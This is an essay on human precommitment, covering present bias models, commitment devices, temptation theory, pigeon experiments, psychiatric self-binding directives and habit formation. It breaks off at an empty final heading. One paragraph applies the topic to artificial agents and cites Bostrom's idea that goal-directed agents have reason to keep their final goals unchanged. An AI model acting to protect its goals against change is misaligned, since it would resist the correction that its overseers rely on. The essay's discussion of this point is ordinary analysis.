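# Human Self-Binding: Changing Preferences or Restricting Options, and What It Suggests About Artificial Agents

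## What self-binding is and why its mechanism matters

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to make oneself more likely to follow one's present plan later. People do it when they expect to want something different later and distrust that later wish. For example, a saver puts money in an account that stays locked until December, or a drinker hands the car keys to a friend before a party. Another drinker resolves to stop after two glasses. Economists, philosophers and political theorists have written about the practice, and many of them start from the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

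In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses, the Latin name for Odysseus, that his ship will pass the Sirens. Their song lures sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier victims. Ulysses wants to hear the song and still get home, but he expects that hearing it will make him want to stay. So he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to add more rope if he begs for release, then stops their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he signals with his brows for the men to free him, and Perimedes and Eurylochus get up and tighten the knots.

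The ropes stop Ulysses from acting on his desire but don't change it. He hears the Sirens and wants to go to them, but can't. The wax leaves the rowers free to row and keeps the desire from arising in them. They are still susceptible, and if the wax were removed within earshot, they would presumably steer for the meadow. Elster (2000) points out in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a book on precommitment that Ulysses bound himself to the mast but put the wax in other people's ears. Strictly speaking, then, only the ropes are self-binding, even though the rowers knew the plan and went along with it.

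Later in the same book the crew rely only on an oath, which is weaker than either. They swear to Ulysses that they will not kill the cattle of the sun god Helios, and then they camp beside the herd. Contrary winds keep them on the island for a month. They keep their word while the grain and wine last. When hunger sets in, Eurylochus, who had tightened the ropes, persuades them that drowning at the gods' hands is better than starving, and they slaughter the best of the cattle.

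A preference ranks one option above another, but theorists disagree about what that ranking is. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines Ulysses in a modern suburb, walking home past a bar called the Sirens and expecting his friends to call him in. On the view Verbeek attributes to Elster, a person prefers the bar if and only if he would choose it when offered both the bar and home. This means nobody can act against his own preference, so merely deciding to walk past cannot help a man who will prefer the bar when he gets there. Verbeek instead treats preferences as comparative judgements of value, which allows a man to rank the bar higher and still go home. This definition is more useful for comparing methods of self-binding because it leaves open whether resolutions work.

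A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. If someone switches from cycling to running to stay healthy, their preference about means has changed, but their goal is still health. The goal would change if they stopped caring about health.

### Present bias in numbers

Suppose a person can have a reward worth 6 today or one worth 10 tomorrow, and counts any reward that isn't immediate at half its worth. Yesterday both rewards were in the future, so the comparison was 3 against 5 and the person planned to wait. Today the 6 counts in full and the 10 still counts as 5, so the person takes the 6, even though neither reward has changed and the person has learned nothing new.

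O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, coined the term "present-biased preferences" for this pattern, in which the earlier of two moments gains relative weight as it gets closer. Their case is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off. In the model they use, a person adds the utility of the present moment to β times the utility of all later moments, which may also be discounted by an ordinary factor δ for each period of delay. The example above sets β at one half and δ at 1.

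Impatience by itself does not produce the reversal. Suppose someone halves the value of a reward for each day of delay. The day before the 6 is available, it is worth 3 to them, and the 10, which is two days off, is worth 2.5. A day later, the 6 is worth 6 and the 10 is worth 5. This person takes the 6 as planned, so they have no change of preference to bind themselves against.

The general version of that point, and the formal problem as a whole, come from Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which has Ulysses' order to his crew as its epigraph. Strotz imagined a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a stretch of time. At the present date τ the person picks the plan that maximises

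∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility it yields, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far off the date is. Strotz then asked whether the person, free to reconsider and meeting no surprises, would stick to the plan. In general the answer is no. As the present moves forward the whole weighting curve moves with it, and two fixed dates that had one relative weight last year have another this year. The plan survives only if λ(t) = kᵗ, which means that each further unit of delay shrinks value by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Strotz called this the harmony case, and saw no reason to think people start out in it.

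The trouble comes from valuing things more as they get closer in time. Giving extra weight to a special date is harmless. If someone prizes champagne on September 26 because it is a birthday, that extra weight does not grow as September approaches. The weight does grow if the champagne matters more merely because it is near.

Counting future rewards at half their value makes the arithmetic easy but overstates the typical bias. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.750 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857). At 0.75, the later reward of 10 counts as 7.5 today, so the average person would wait. The early reward would tempt that person only if it were worth more than 7.5, or more than 9.38 if the rewards were money. Reversals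 should therefore be common when the two options are close in value or the temptation can be consumed immediately, and rarer with cash.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. In the β model, preferences hold steady until the reward is imminent and then jump. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, defends a smooth curve on which a reward's value is its immediate value divided by 1 + k × delay. With k at 1 per day, the comparison is about 0.55 against 0.83 ten days before the choice, 3 against 3.33 the day before, and again 6 against 5 on the day itself. The plan to wait therefore weakens gradually as the day approaches. Both models predict that the person gives in, and the simpler β model is enough for most purposes. They differ over whether a resolution can hold while the temptation is in full view, which Ainslie thinks the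 β model explains badly.

### Sophisticated and naive agents

Whether people bind themselves depends on whether they expect the reversal. A sophisticated person correctly predicts her own present bias. A naive person underestimates it and, in the extreme case that O'Donoghue and Rabin analyse, expects no reversal at all. On the day before, the naive person expects to wait, so she sees no use in a device that would enforce waiting. The sophisticated person expects to take the 6. That day she values the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 5, so she would immediately give up as much as 2 for a device that guaranteed the 10.

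Foresight without a commitment device can make a person worse off. Suppose another reward, worth 14, is available the day after tomorrow. Today a naive person plans to wait for the 14, because it counts as 7 and the immediate reward is only 6. Tomorrow the 10 is immediate and the 14 still counts as 7, so he takes the 10. A sophisticated person knows today that she would take the 10 tomorrow. Today that 10 counts as only 5, so she takes the 6 and ends up with less than the naive person, even though she predicted her own behavior correctly. O'Donoghue and Rabin show more generally that when rewards are immediate, sophisticated people give in sooner than naive people with the same bias. Sophisticated people have the advantage with unpleasant chores, because a naive person can keep putting a chore off, believing each time that he will do it tomorrow. If the sophisticated person were offered a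 lock that kept her from taking any reward until the 14 arrived, she would accept it, since the 14 counts as 7 today and she would otherwise take the 6.

A person can also fall between these extremes, knowing about the bias but misjudging its size. Suppose she thinks she will give future rewards a weight of 0.57, when she will actually give them 0.5. She expects to choose between 6 now and 5.7 later, so she arranges a fine of 0.5 for taking the early reward, which should be enough to make her wait. When the day comes, the choice is between 5.5 and 5, so she takes the early reward and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than if she had used no device.

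### Restricted options, changed preferences and resolutions

Several fixes would get the person in the original example to wait. The table shows the comparison on the day itself with each one applied.

| Repair | What changes | Comparison on the day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 against 5 | Takes the 6 |
| Delete the early reward | The 6 is no longer on offer | 5 alone | Waits |
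| Attach a penalty of 2 | Taking the 6 costs 2 on the spot | 4 against 5 | Waits |
| Raise the weight on the future to 0.7 | The person cares more about tomorrow | 6 against 7 | Waits |
| Cut the appeal of the early reward to 4 | The person wants it less | 4 against 5 | Waits |
| Resolve to wait | Nothing | 6 against 5 | Waits, if the resolution holds |

Deletion and penalties restrict a person's options without changing what she wants. An immediate penalty is enough if it exceeds 1, but a penalty that arrives tomorrow must exceed 2, since it too counts half. These arrangements are commitment devices when a person enters them voluntarily, and Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) adds delay and deliberate ignorance to the list.

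Raising the weight on the future and cutting the appeal of the early reward are changes of preference. If the weight rises above 0.6 or the appeal falls below 5, the person no longer wants the early reward enough to take it, although every option remains available on the same terms.

A resolution changes neither the options nor the desires. The person still ranks 6 above 5 at the moment of choice but holds to the plan anyway. This is the hardest of the repairs to explain, and it is impossible if preferring an option just means choosing it. Verbeek explains it by arguing that a plan already made renders some options inadmissible without making them unavailable. Ulysses can still walk into the bar, but doing so would be irrational given his plan.

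Writers also disagree about terms. Ainslie does not count external devices as self-control, whereas the article *Ulysses' will* counts them as self-control but not as willpower. "Self-binding" covers the whole range, and the disagreement matters little.

In the table, the penalty and the loss of appeal both leave a comparison of 4 against 5, so the person waits in either case. An observer who saw only the waiting could not tell which had happened. Once the penalty lapsed, only the person who had faced it would go back to taking the 6.

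Strotz had already seen this difficulty. He distinguished precommitment from consistent planning. Precommitment means making future conduct irrevocable or arranging a penalty for misbehaving. A consistent planner instead rules out the plans she accepts she will disobey and picks the best of the rest. In the example, she would plan on the 6 from the start. That removes the inconsistency but does not get her the 10, so consistent planning adapts to the problem and is not a form of self-binding.

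Strotz supposed, without offering data, that most people are born with a bias towards the near future and that upbringing affects it in one of two ways. Some people's tastes change, so that they discount at a constant rate and are never again attracted to precommitment. Others learn to behave consistently but keep the original bias. They still use a good binding arrangement when they find one (Strotz took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, forgoing the interest), and they occasionally lapse into splurges and binges. If he was right, a continuing appetite for commitment devices is a sign that the bias remains.

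Whether the earlier self should prevail is a separate question. Pelc (2026), in the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question was easy for Homer's crew, because they had a goddess's warning and an order that expressly covered Ulysses's later plea. Strotz doubted that there was a general answer, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" whose interests conflict as those of different people do. He suggested trusting people when they divide things between dates that are all at least a couple of years away. He was more worried about arrangements that bring pleasure now and burdens later, such as borrowing for a spree, which binds the future as firmly as a savings contract does.

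Verbeek adds a case in which binding would be a mistake. An eleven-year-old boy finds girls repellent but expects to feel differently in a few years. He has no good reason to swear off their company for life, because what is good for him will have changed by then. Ulysses, outside the bar, instead expects to judge badly. Expecting one's preferences to change is therefore not enough to justify self-binding; one also needs some reason to distrust one's later judgement.

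The choice of mechanism also matters for artificial agents, if they can predict their own later behaviour and act on the prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any goal-directed agent has reason to keep its present final goals unchanged, which he calls goal-content integrity. Such an agent should favour removing options or attaching penalties to them, since both leave its goals as they were. But an agent that can rewrite its own goals may find it easy to change its preferences instead. A person who wishes to care more about tomorrow can't simply choose to, whereas a program might store the weight it gives to the future as a number and raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 in a single step. Even an agent that protects its goals might accept this edit if it regarded the weight as a fault in how it pursues its goals rather than as one of them.

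## The case for restricting options

Someone who expects to want the wrong thing later can try to change that desire or the circumstances she will face. The social theorist Jon Elster and the economist Thomas Schelling both favour changing the circumstances, because she has more control over them in advance than over her later desires. She can lock a door or throw away a packet of cigarettes today, while she still wants to, and the door will still be locked and the cigarettes gone when the craving comes tonight.

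Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), distinguishes errors that people learn to avoid from errors that persist. Everyone learns that a stick in water only looks broken, so the illusion does no harm. Other tendencies persist even when people understand them, and against these he recommends precautions, which he calls second-best rationality. He doubts that effort at the moment of temptation can replace these precautions. Counting to ten takes a detachment that angry people tend to lack. Someone who gets aggressive when drunk could go to the office party resolved not to drink, but she would do better to stay home or bring her spouse. Verbeek reports that Elster also advises a person who merely foresees a change of preference to treat it as foreseeable weakness of will and use a commitment device.

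Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, compares managing oneself with managing someone else. A parent puts mittens on a child with chickenpox to keep the child from scratching while asleep. An adult with hives can put mittens on herself for the same reason, because a sleeping person can't be persuaded to stop scratching.

People who foresee a change in their preferences need not restrict their options, as with the boy who will outgrow his dislike of girls. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight normally books a room with a television. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes asking for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch, and says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He foresees the same preference as the ordinary traveller but tries to stop himself from acting on it.

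### Reasons and devices

Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) rests on a distinction between reasons and devices for precommitment. A reason is what the person is guarding against, and a device is the means of doing so. The reasons in the first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, are passion, preference change and two kinds of time-inconsistency, one of which is the preference reversal caused by present bias.

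Distinguishing between reasons for self-binding is useful because a device that suits one may be useless for another. Elster describes two diners who regret eating dessert. One craves it when he sees the trolley, so he should eat where desserts appear only on the menu. The other gives in because the pleasure is close in time, so he does better at a restaurant that takes dessert orders at the start of the meal.

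The most direct way to bind oneself is to remove an option. Members of a Christmas savings club can't withdraw their money early, so they can't spend it before the holiday. Schelling notes that they sometimes accept lower interest in exchange. People have also paid for restrictions less formally. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, cites the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that small shops survived in poor neighbourhoods despite high prices. Customers who couldn't leave alcohol alone at home were in effect paying the shopkeeper to store it and sell it to them a little at a time.

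Another device is to leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. When Charles de Gaulle wanted to stop smoking, he told all his friends, so that a relapse would be embarrassing. Doctors being treated at an addiction clinic in Denver could accept a much larger penalty by writing a letter to the state medical board that confessed to cocaine use and asked it to revoke their licence. The clinic sent the letter if they tested positive. Elster also includes arrangements that reward waiting, such as a high-interest account.

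The Denver clinic also used delay. A doctor could withdraw from the scheme and get the letter back, but only two weeks after submitting a notarised request, and cancelling the request meant that any new one started the two weeks again. Many doctors submitted a request, and all of them cancelled it before the two weeks were up. Delay should work especially well against emotions, because they fade quickly. Yet Elster finds that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counter emotions, and he suggests that they may lack the means. One exception is covenant marriage, available in Arkansas, Arizona and Louisiana, in which couples typically agree to wait two years for a divorce instead of six months. Fewer than 1% of marrying couples chose it.

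Deliberate ignorance keeps the temptation, or some fact about it, out of mind. A gambler can cancel his subscription to a betting sheet, and someone afraid of heights can pull down the blind on an aeroplane window. Ainslie warns that people who control their impulses by controlling their attention may also miss information they need.

Finally, a person can enlist others, but the helpers have to be independent enough to disobey. Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops, where he bought opium. When the man blocked a doorway, Coleridge said that an unforeseen emergency had arisen and threatened to sue him for assault. Mao Zedong told his staff to ignore any orders he gave after taking sleeping pills, then took the pills and ordered an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. When the aide asked whether his words counted, Mao said they did. Elster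 thinks organisations are more reliable than individual helpers. In 1996 Missouri began letting compulsive gamblers ban themselves for life from its riverboat casinos. Those who broke the ban risked a trespassing charge and the loss of any winnings.

In his chapter summary, Elster treats preference change as something to guard against, but in several of his examples people use it as a device to bind themselves. A dieter takes a pill that weakens hunger. A sex offender about to leave prison in Texas asks for castration to curb his urges. Elster also notes in the preface that people precommit themselves against anger and sometimes precommit themselves *to* anger, to get their way. The advice to act on whatever one can control favours restricting options only where desires are harder to control than options, and a reliable diet pill would remove that advantage.

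### Why a smaller menu can be worth more

The devices so far are for people who would otherwise give in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show why someone who would have resisted might also pay for a restriction. In their model a person chooses twice. In period 0 she picks a menu, meaning the set of items she will be able to choose from, and in period 1 she picks an item. In standard theory an extra item can't make a menu worse, because she can ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer drop that assumption. They give each item a value u, which is what it is worth to her when it is the only thing on the menu, and a value v, which measures how tempting it is. In period 1 she takes the item with the highest u + v. Seen from period 0, a menu B is worth

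U(B) = max (u + v) − max v,

where both maxima run over the items in B. The subtracted term is the pull of the most tempting item within reach, whether or not she takes it.

Suppose fruit has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and cake has a u of 2. A menu of only fruit is worth 5, and a menu of only cake is worth 2 however tempting the cake is, because v cancels out when a menu has only one option. The table shows the menu that offers both.

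| Temptation of the cake (v) | Fruit, u + v | Cake, u + v | She picks | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Fruit | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Fruit | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Cake | 6 − 4 = 2 |

When the cake's temptation is 2, she eats the fruit, but resisting the cake leaves her 2 worse off. She would give up as much as 2 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake, even though she would never have ordered it. When the temptation is 4, she gives in, and having fruit on the menu does her no good. In Strotz's account of changing preferences, by contrast, an option she is sure to refuse does her no harm, so she would give up nothing to remove it.

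People's choices can reveal this cost even if they never report a feeling. If a person, asked in advance, strictly prefers committing to the later, larger reward over leaving the decision open, the early reward is a temptation for her. If she then waits even when nobody restricts her, in the model she is exercising costly self-control. In 2002 Gul and Pesendorfer could cite few studies of whether people have such preferences. One had found that shoppers buy tempting goods in small quantities even when larger ones are discounted. Field trials of commitment devices have since provided much more evidence.

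In the model, removing the cake raises the menu's worth from 3 to 5, and so does cutting the cake's temptation from 2 to 0. The model therefore does not show that restricting options is better than changing one's desires. A person who prefers to remove the cake must believe that doing so is easier than reducing the desire for it.

### Pigeons and rats

Ulysses bound himself because a goddess had told him what he would do, but pigeons can learn a form of self-binding without any forecast. In an experiment that Ainslie first published in 1974, pigeons repeatedly chose between a small amount of food immediately and a larger amount a few seconds later. They took the immediate food on nearly every trial. Ainslie then let them make a response, several seconds before the choice, that made the small reward unavailable. Some of the birds came to do so regularly.

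He also ran controls to check that the birds weren't just inclined to make the response. They did not make it when it had no effect, when it was needed to make the early reward available, or when they could make it only a very short time before the choice. The kind of discount curve Ainslie favours explains this last result. Suppose the small reward is worth 2 and the large one 4, the large one comes three seconds later, and value is divided by 1 plus the delay in seconds. At the moment of choice, the small reward is valued at 2 and the large one at 1. Ten seconds earlier, the values are about 0.18 and 0.29, so a response that secures the large reward is attractive. One second before the choice, they are 1 and 0.8, so the response is no longer attractive.

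Other researchers found that pigeons learned the response more readily when it had its own key. Rats learned a version with punishments, in which pressing a bar committed them to a small early electric shock and spared them a larger one later. The longer the delay before the early shock, the more likely they were to press. People do much the same when they book a dental appointment well in advance and would face a penalty for cancelling.

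Ainslie concludes that animals can learn this kind of precommitment without "higher" mental functions, simply because they prefer the better outcome until the worse one becomes more attractive. A pigeon doesn't need to know that it is impatient, but in this case the experimenter supplied the device, the birds faced the same choice repeatedly, and only some of them learned to use it. Someone who wants to bind herself against a new temptation, or with a device that doesn't exist yet, presumably does need to reason about her own future behaviour.

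### Which self has authority?

None of this explains why the self who imposes a restriction should overrule the self who later wants it lifted. Schelling met this problem as a child. Inspired by a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision each evening, while he was warm. In the night he woke too cold to fetch the blanket and resolved to use it the next night, but when evening came he was warm again and left it off. The restriction worked, but decades later Schelling still didn't know whether he should have let his warm self decide.

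His 1982 lecture takes a much harsher case from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them to stop. Almost anyone would side with the sailors, as Schelling did at first, thinking that in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. He then asked what the thanks would prove. Gratitude that others suffered for one's sake does not show that they were treated fairly, and the Ahab who recovers is not the one in pain. He might hesitate to repeat his thanks if the other leg also had to be burned. Schelling concluded that he could no more weigh the hour of agony against the later years of life than he could weigh one person's pain against another's pleasure. He was taking sides, and from a comfortable position. He made a similar admission about the sleeper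 who won't get up, noting that he wrote "only when I am awake."

Elster proposes treating the self that plans ahead as the authentic one, because it typically tries to constrain the other self, which thinks only of the present episode. This fits the drinker who hands over his car keys, but it fits less well with anorexia, which Schelling mentions as a challenge to the usual sympathy for abstinence. A person with anorexia may plan carefully to defeat her own hunger, and few bystanders would want to help her do it.

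Schelling came to suspect that the search for the authentic self was a mistake. He imagined a patient who pleads every night to be allowed to die and is relieved every day that nobody listened. The night self may be in agony that the day self forgets, or it may be in a gloom that always lifts by morning. Both selves may be authentic, in which case bystanders have to decide what is fair to two parties with opposed needs.

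Gul and Pesendorfer avoid having to choose between a person's earlier and later selves by not dividing her into selves at all. In their model, her preferences never change, and her interest is whatever she chooses before temptation arrives. They consider it an advantage that the model can be tested. If it implies that smokers should want a higher cigarette tax, and smokers vote against one, the model is wrong. But defining a person's interest by her untempted choices already favours the earlier self, so someone who doubts that self's authority has no reason to accept the definition.

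American law, as Schelling described it, does very little to help the earlier self bind the later one. A man can check into a weight-loss camp and agree that the managers earn no fee unless they keep him there, but they must still let him go when he asks, and he can't sue them afterwards for doing so. The recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, so a promise to oneself can't be legally binding. Enlisting in the army is binding only because the army has its own interest in keeping the recruit.

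Schelling thought this left a gap in the law, but he was wary of filling it. People might bind themselves while the wrong self was in control. A smoker who had agreed to pay a forfeit for every lapse might learn that he was terminally ill and had little reason left to quit. Schelling worried most about coercion, because once people can bind themselves, judges, employers and spouses can demand that they do. A Los Angeles judge, for example, had offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. Schelling recommended cautious experiments, and he thought the dangers were smallest where the government did not have to enforce the arrangement. The difficulty grows when one group binds another, which is partly why Elster gave up his early view of constitutions as precommitment devices.

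### Psychiatric Ulysses contracts

Schelling discussed a proposal to let patients authorise a psychiatrist, in advance, to commit them to hospital during a later episode even if they refused at the time. These documents are now called self-binding directives or Ulysses contracts. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022) explains that a patient draws one up with the treatment team, and a representative of the team also signs it. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, it includes the patient's advance consent to involuntary admission or treatment, which she cannot revoke in the circumstances for which she gave it.

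The hardest practical question is when to act on a self-binding directive. If clinicians wait until the patient has plainly lost the capacity to decide, much of the harm may already have happened, but if they act at the first signs, they may overrule someone who is still competent. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) quotes one of its researchers, who expects that admission at the start of a crisis will usually mean a shorter stay. This is a clinical judgement rather than a measured effect, because the quotation comes from the announcement of a review that collected arguments from the academic literature, *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023).

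Countries differ on whether a patient's earlier decision about treatment binds them later. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. The legislature updated the rules in 2020. German law had no explicit provision for them as of 2022. Norway lets people commit themselves irrevocably to three weeks of psychiatric treatment, but Elster thinks the scheme fails because doctors have the right, but no duty, to hold the patient. He would let patients sue a hospital that released them early at their own request. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) explains that Swiss doctors may depart from an ordinary advance directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's current wishes.

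The largest study of patients' own views is a British survey by Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. The researchers analysed written reasons from 565 of the 932. Of these 565 people, 463 endorsed the idea, and 89% of those who endorsed it said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Looking back on being detained, one respondent would have agreed with the statement, but added that "my views were very different at the time due to my illness".

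Of the 65 who gave reasons for rejecting the directives, 26 said their thinking when unwell is valid, and about half had practical concerns about writing and using the documents. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than most of these critics. It rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

The survey has weaknesses. It went to 20,134 people on a charity's mailing list, and only 5.61% completed it or a parallel questionnaire for carers. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. Still, they had better grounds for an opinion than Schelling had about Ahab. Of the 565 respondents, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained, so many had known both illness and recovery. A person who has been through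 several episodes can compare the two states from memory, whereas Ahab had to decide about the iron before he had felt it. Supporters of self-binding were also more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% against 25%).

Evidence on outcomes comes mainly from documents that do not bind the patient. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites systematic reviews in which written statements of a patient's treatment preferences reduced detentions by up to 25%. The 2025 reform of the UK's Mental Health Act provides for patients to be offered such documents. A patient who makes one records her wishes but can still refuse treatment later, so we can't infer from the reduction whether an irrevocable clause would work better.

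## The case for changing what one wants

A locked account or a signed directive leaves the desire as strong as it was, so the person needs the restriction again whenever the temptation returns. If Ulysses had sailed past the Sirens every spring, he would have needed ropes and a crew he could trust each time. He could have sailed past alone if he no longer cared for the song.

The diner in Gul and Pesendorfer's model gains as much from losing her taste for cake as from eating at a restaurant that doesn't serve it. But she has to find such a restaurant every time she eats out, whereas losing the taste helps her at every meal.

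A person who still has the desire has a motive to get around the restriction. Coleridge threatened to sue the man he had hired to keep him away from opium, and many of the doctors in Denver asked for their letters back. Someone who has stopped wanting opium has no reason to look for a loophole, and opportunities she failed to foresee won't tempt her.

This case assumes that people can change their desires on purpose. Nobody can drop a craving just by deciding to, so the case depends on an indirect method. The oldest suggestion is practice.

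### Acting as if one already had the desire

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguishes two people who both behave well. The continent man has appetites that pull against his reason, and he masters them. The temperate man's appetites agree with his reason, so he has nothing to master. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he is glad to abstain, but not if he resents it. Ulysses, who strains at the mast, is not temperate by this standard.

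Aristotle holds that people become temperate the way they become lyre players, through practice. Practice can't produce every disposition, since a stone won't learn to move upwards even if someone throws it up ten thousand times. But human beings are able to acquire virtues, and they develop them fully through habit. Abstaining makes a person temperate, and being temperate makes it easier to abstain.

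The claim that people become temperate by performing temperate acts seems circular, since anyone who performs them would appear to be temperate already. Aristotle replies that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because another person told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge. Likewise, a temperate person acts knowingly, for the sake of the act itself and from a settled character. A beginner can perform the same acts before meeting these conditions, and the motive grows as he repeats them.

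If that is right, restrictions might help start the process, because a locked cupboard also makes a person abstain. But if she abstains only because it is locked, she is not choosing to abstain, and that choice is part of what she is supposed to be practising. Trials that reward people for practising a behaviour give some evidence on whether it continues after the rewards stop.

Aristotle was also thinking mainly of upbringing. He held that the habits people form in youth make "all the difference", and that a love of pleasure that has grown up with us since infancy is hard to rub off. An adult who wants new desires has to train herself as parents and lawgivers train children, while she still has the old ones.

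Pascal gives advice to such an adult in the *Pensées*. His wager is that a person unsure whether God exists should bet that he does, because the stake is finite and the possible prize is an infinitely happy life. Pascal imagines an unbeliever who accepts this argument but still can't believe. He tells the man that his passions are the real obstacle, and that he should weaken them instead of looking for more proofs. The man should copy people who were once in his position by taking holy water, having masses said and acting as if he believed. Pascal says this will make him believe and will also dull his sharpness of mind. The man answers that this is what he fears, and Pascal asks him what he has to lose.

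Some people say they would give up pleasure if only they had faith. Pascal replies that they would soon have faith if they gave up pleasure. He can't give them faith, but they can test his claim by giving up pleasure.

Elster reads this advice as a plan for changing oneself, in which a person uses his conduct, which he controls, to alter things he doesn't control. The change has to be indirect. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster considers it logically impossible to will oneself to believe or to be spontaneous. Elster (2003), in *Pascal and decision theory*, also credits Pascal with a psychology that allows for unstable desires and self-deception.

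Pascal's unbeliever runs a serious risk of deceiving himself, because he sets out to acquire a belief for its rewards, which have no bearing on whether it is true. The risk is smaller with desires. Someone who took up running for her health and came to love it has not made a mistake about anything. So Pascal's method may be easier to defend for changing desires than for changing beliefs.

Pascal also explains why a change made by custom should last. Reason works slowly and depends on many principles, and nobody can keep them all in mind for long. Custom doesn't require this attention. A dieter who relies on arguments against cake has to go through them at every meal, and on some evenings she will be too tired.

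### Habit as a stock

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the idea that practice feeds desire into a model. A person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is her consumption of the habit-forming good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock left behind by past consumption of c. The stock changes according to

dS/dt = c − δS − h(D).

Consumption adds to the stock, a fraction δ of the stock wears off each period, and the person can spend an amount D to wear it down faster. In the model, people can therefore work deliberately on their own habits, and the model implies that they do so more when the stock is large.

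For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger S lowers utility. The smoker is worse off overall and gets less from a given number of cigarettes than she once did. But a larger S can also raise the value of one more cigarette. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. This happens when

(σ + 2δ) · α_cS > −α_SS.

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, α_cS measures how much the stock raises the value of further consumption, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from each addition grows as the stock rises. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, because they give less weight to that harm.

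Suppose that half of a smoker's stock wears off each year, and that her best plan, given her tastes and the price, is to smoke 0.6 × S − 2 cigarettes a day, where S is her stock. The numbers are invented, but the simplest version of the model produces straight-line rules like this one. At a stock of 20 she smokes 10 a day, which replaces the 10 units that wear off. At a stock of 22 she smokes 11.2, so the stock rises to 22.2 and the next year she smokes slightly more.

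Now suppose she spends a year somewhere without cigarettes. Her stock falls to 11, and when she comes home she smokes 4.6 a day under the same rule. That is less than the 5.5 units that wear off, so the stock keeps shrinking. She smokes about 4.1 a day the following year and none from the eighth year on. The year away changed her later choices, although her utility function, her income and the price of cigarettes stayed the same.

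The pause has to be long enough to bring her stock below the threshold of 20. A heavier smoker with a stock of 44 would come home from the same year with 22, start again at 11.2 a day and smoke more each year. Becker and Murphy use such thresholds to explain how a stressful period can leave a lasting addiction. They note that most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam stopped after returning home, but many did not.

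When the link between past and present consumption is very strong, the amount she smokes no longer varies smoothly with her stock of past consumption. Just above some critical stock she smokes heavily, and just below it she quits at once. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only in abrupt withdrawal. If she is not going to smoke next year, a cigarette today adds little to the pleasure of later ones, so she has little reason to taper off.

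The same equations describe good habits, and the paper's examples include jogging and religion. In a good habit, the stock raises utility, and someone who wants to become a keen jogger can build it up on purpose, much as Aristotle and Pascal recommend. But this stock also wears off. A jogger who stops for a year loses some of her taste for running, so a changed desire may need upkeep just as ropes do, although the upkeep is easier because by then she enjoys it.

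Practice might also change how much a person cares about the future. *Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences* (Chesterley, 2015) models a person whose present bias depends on how much self-control she exercises. If she saves, she comes to value the future more and saves more, but if she spends, she cares less and less about later costs and spends more, in extreme cases until all her money is gone. Some people in the model save partly because they want to have better preferences.

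Chesterley also tested the short-term effect of indulgence in a laboratory experiment. Dieters who had been made to eat a piece of chocolate beforehand ate more chocolate during the experiment. Their desire for chocolate may have grown, but Chesterley allows that they may have eaten more because their hands were already sticky or because they felt they had already broken their diet. The experiment lasted a single session, so it gives little support to claims about lasting change.

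### Choosing an outlook

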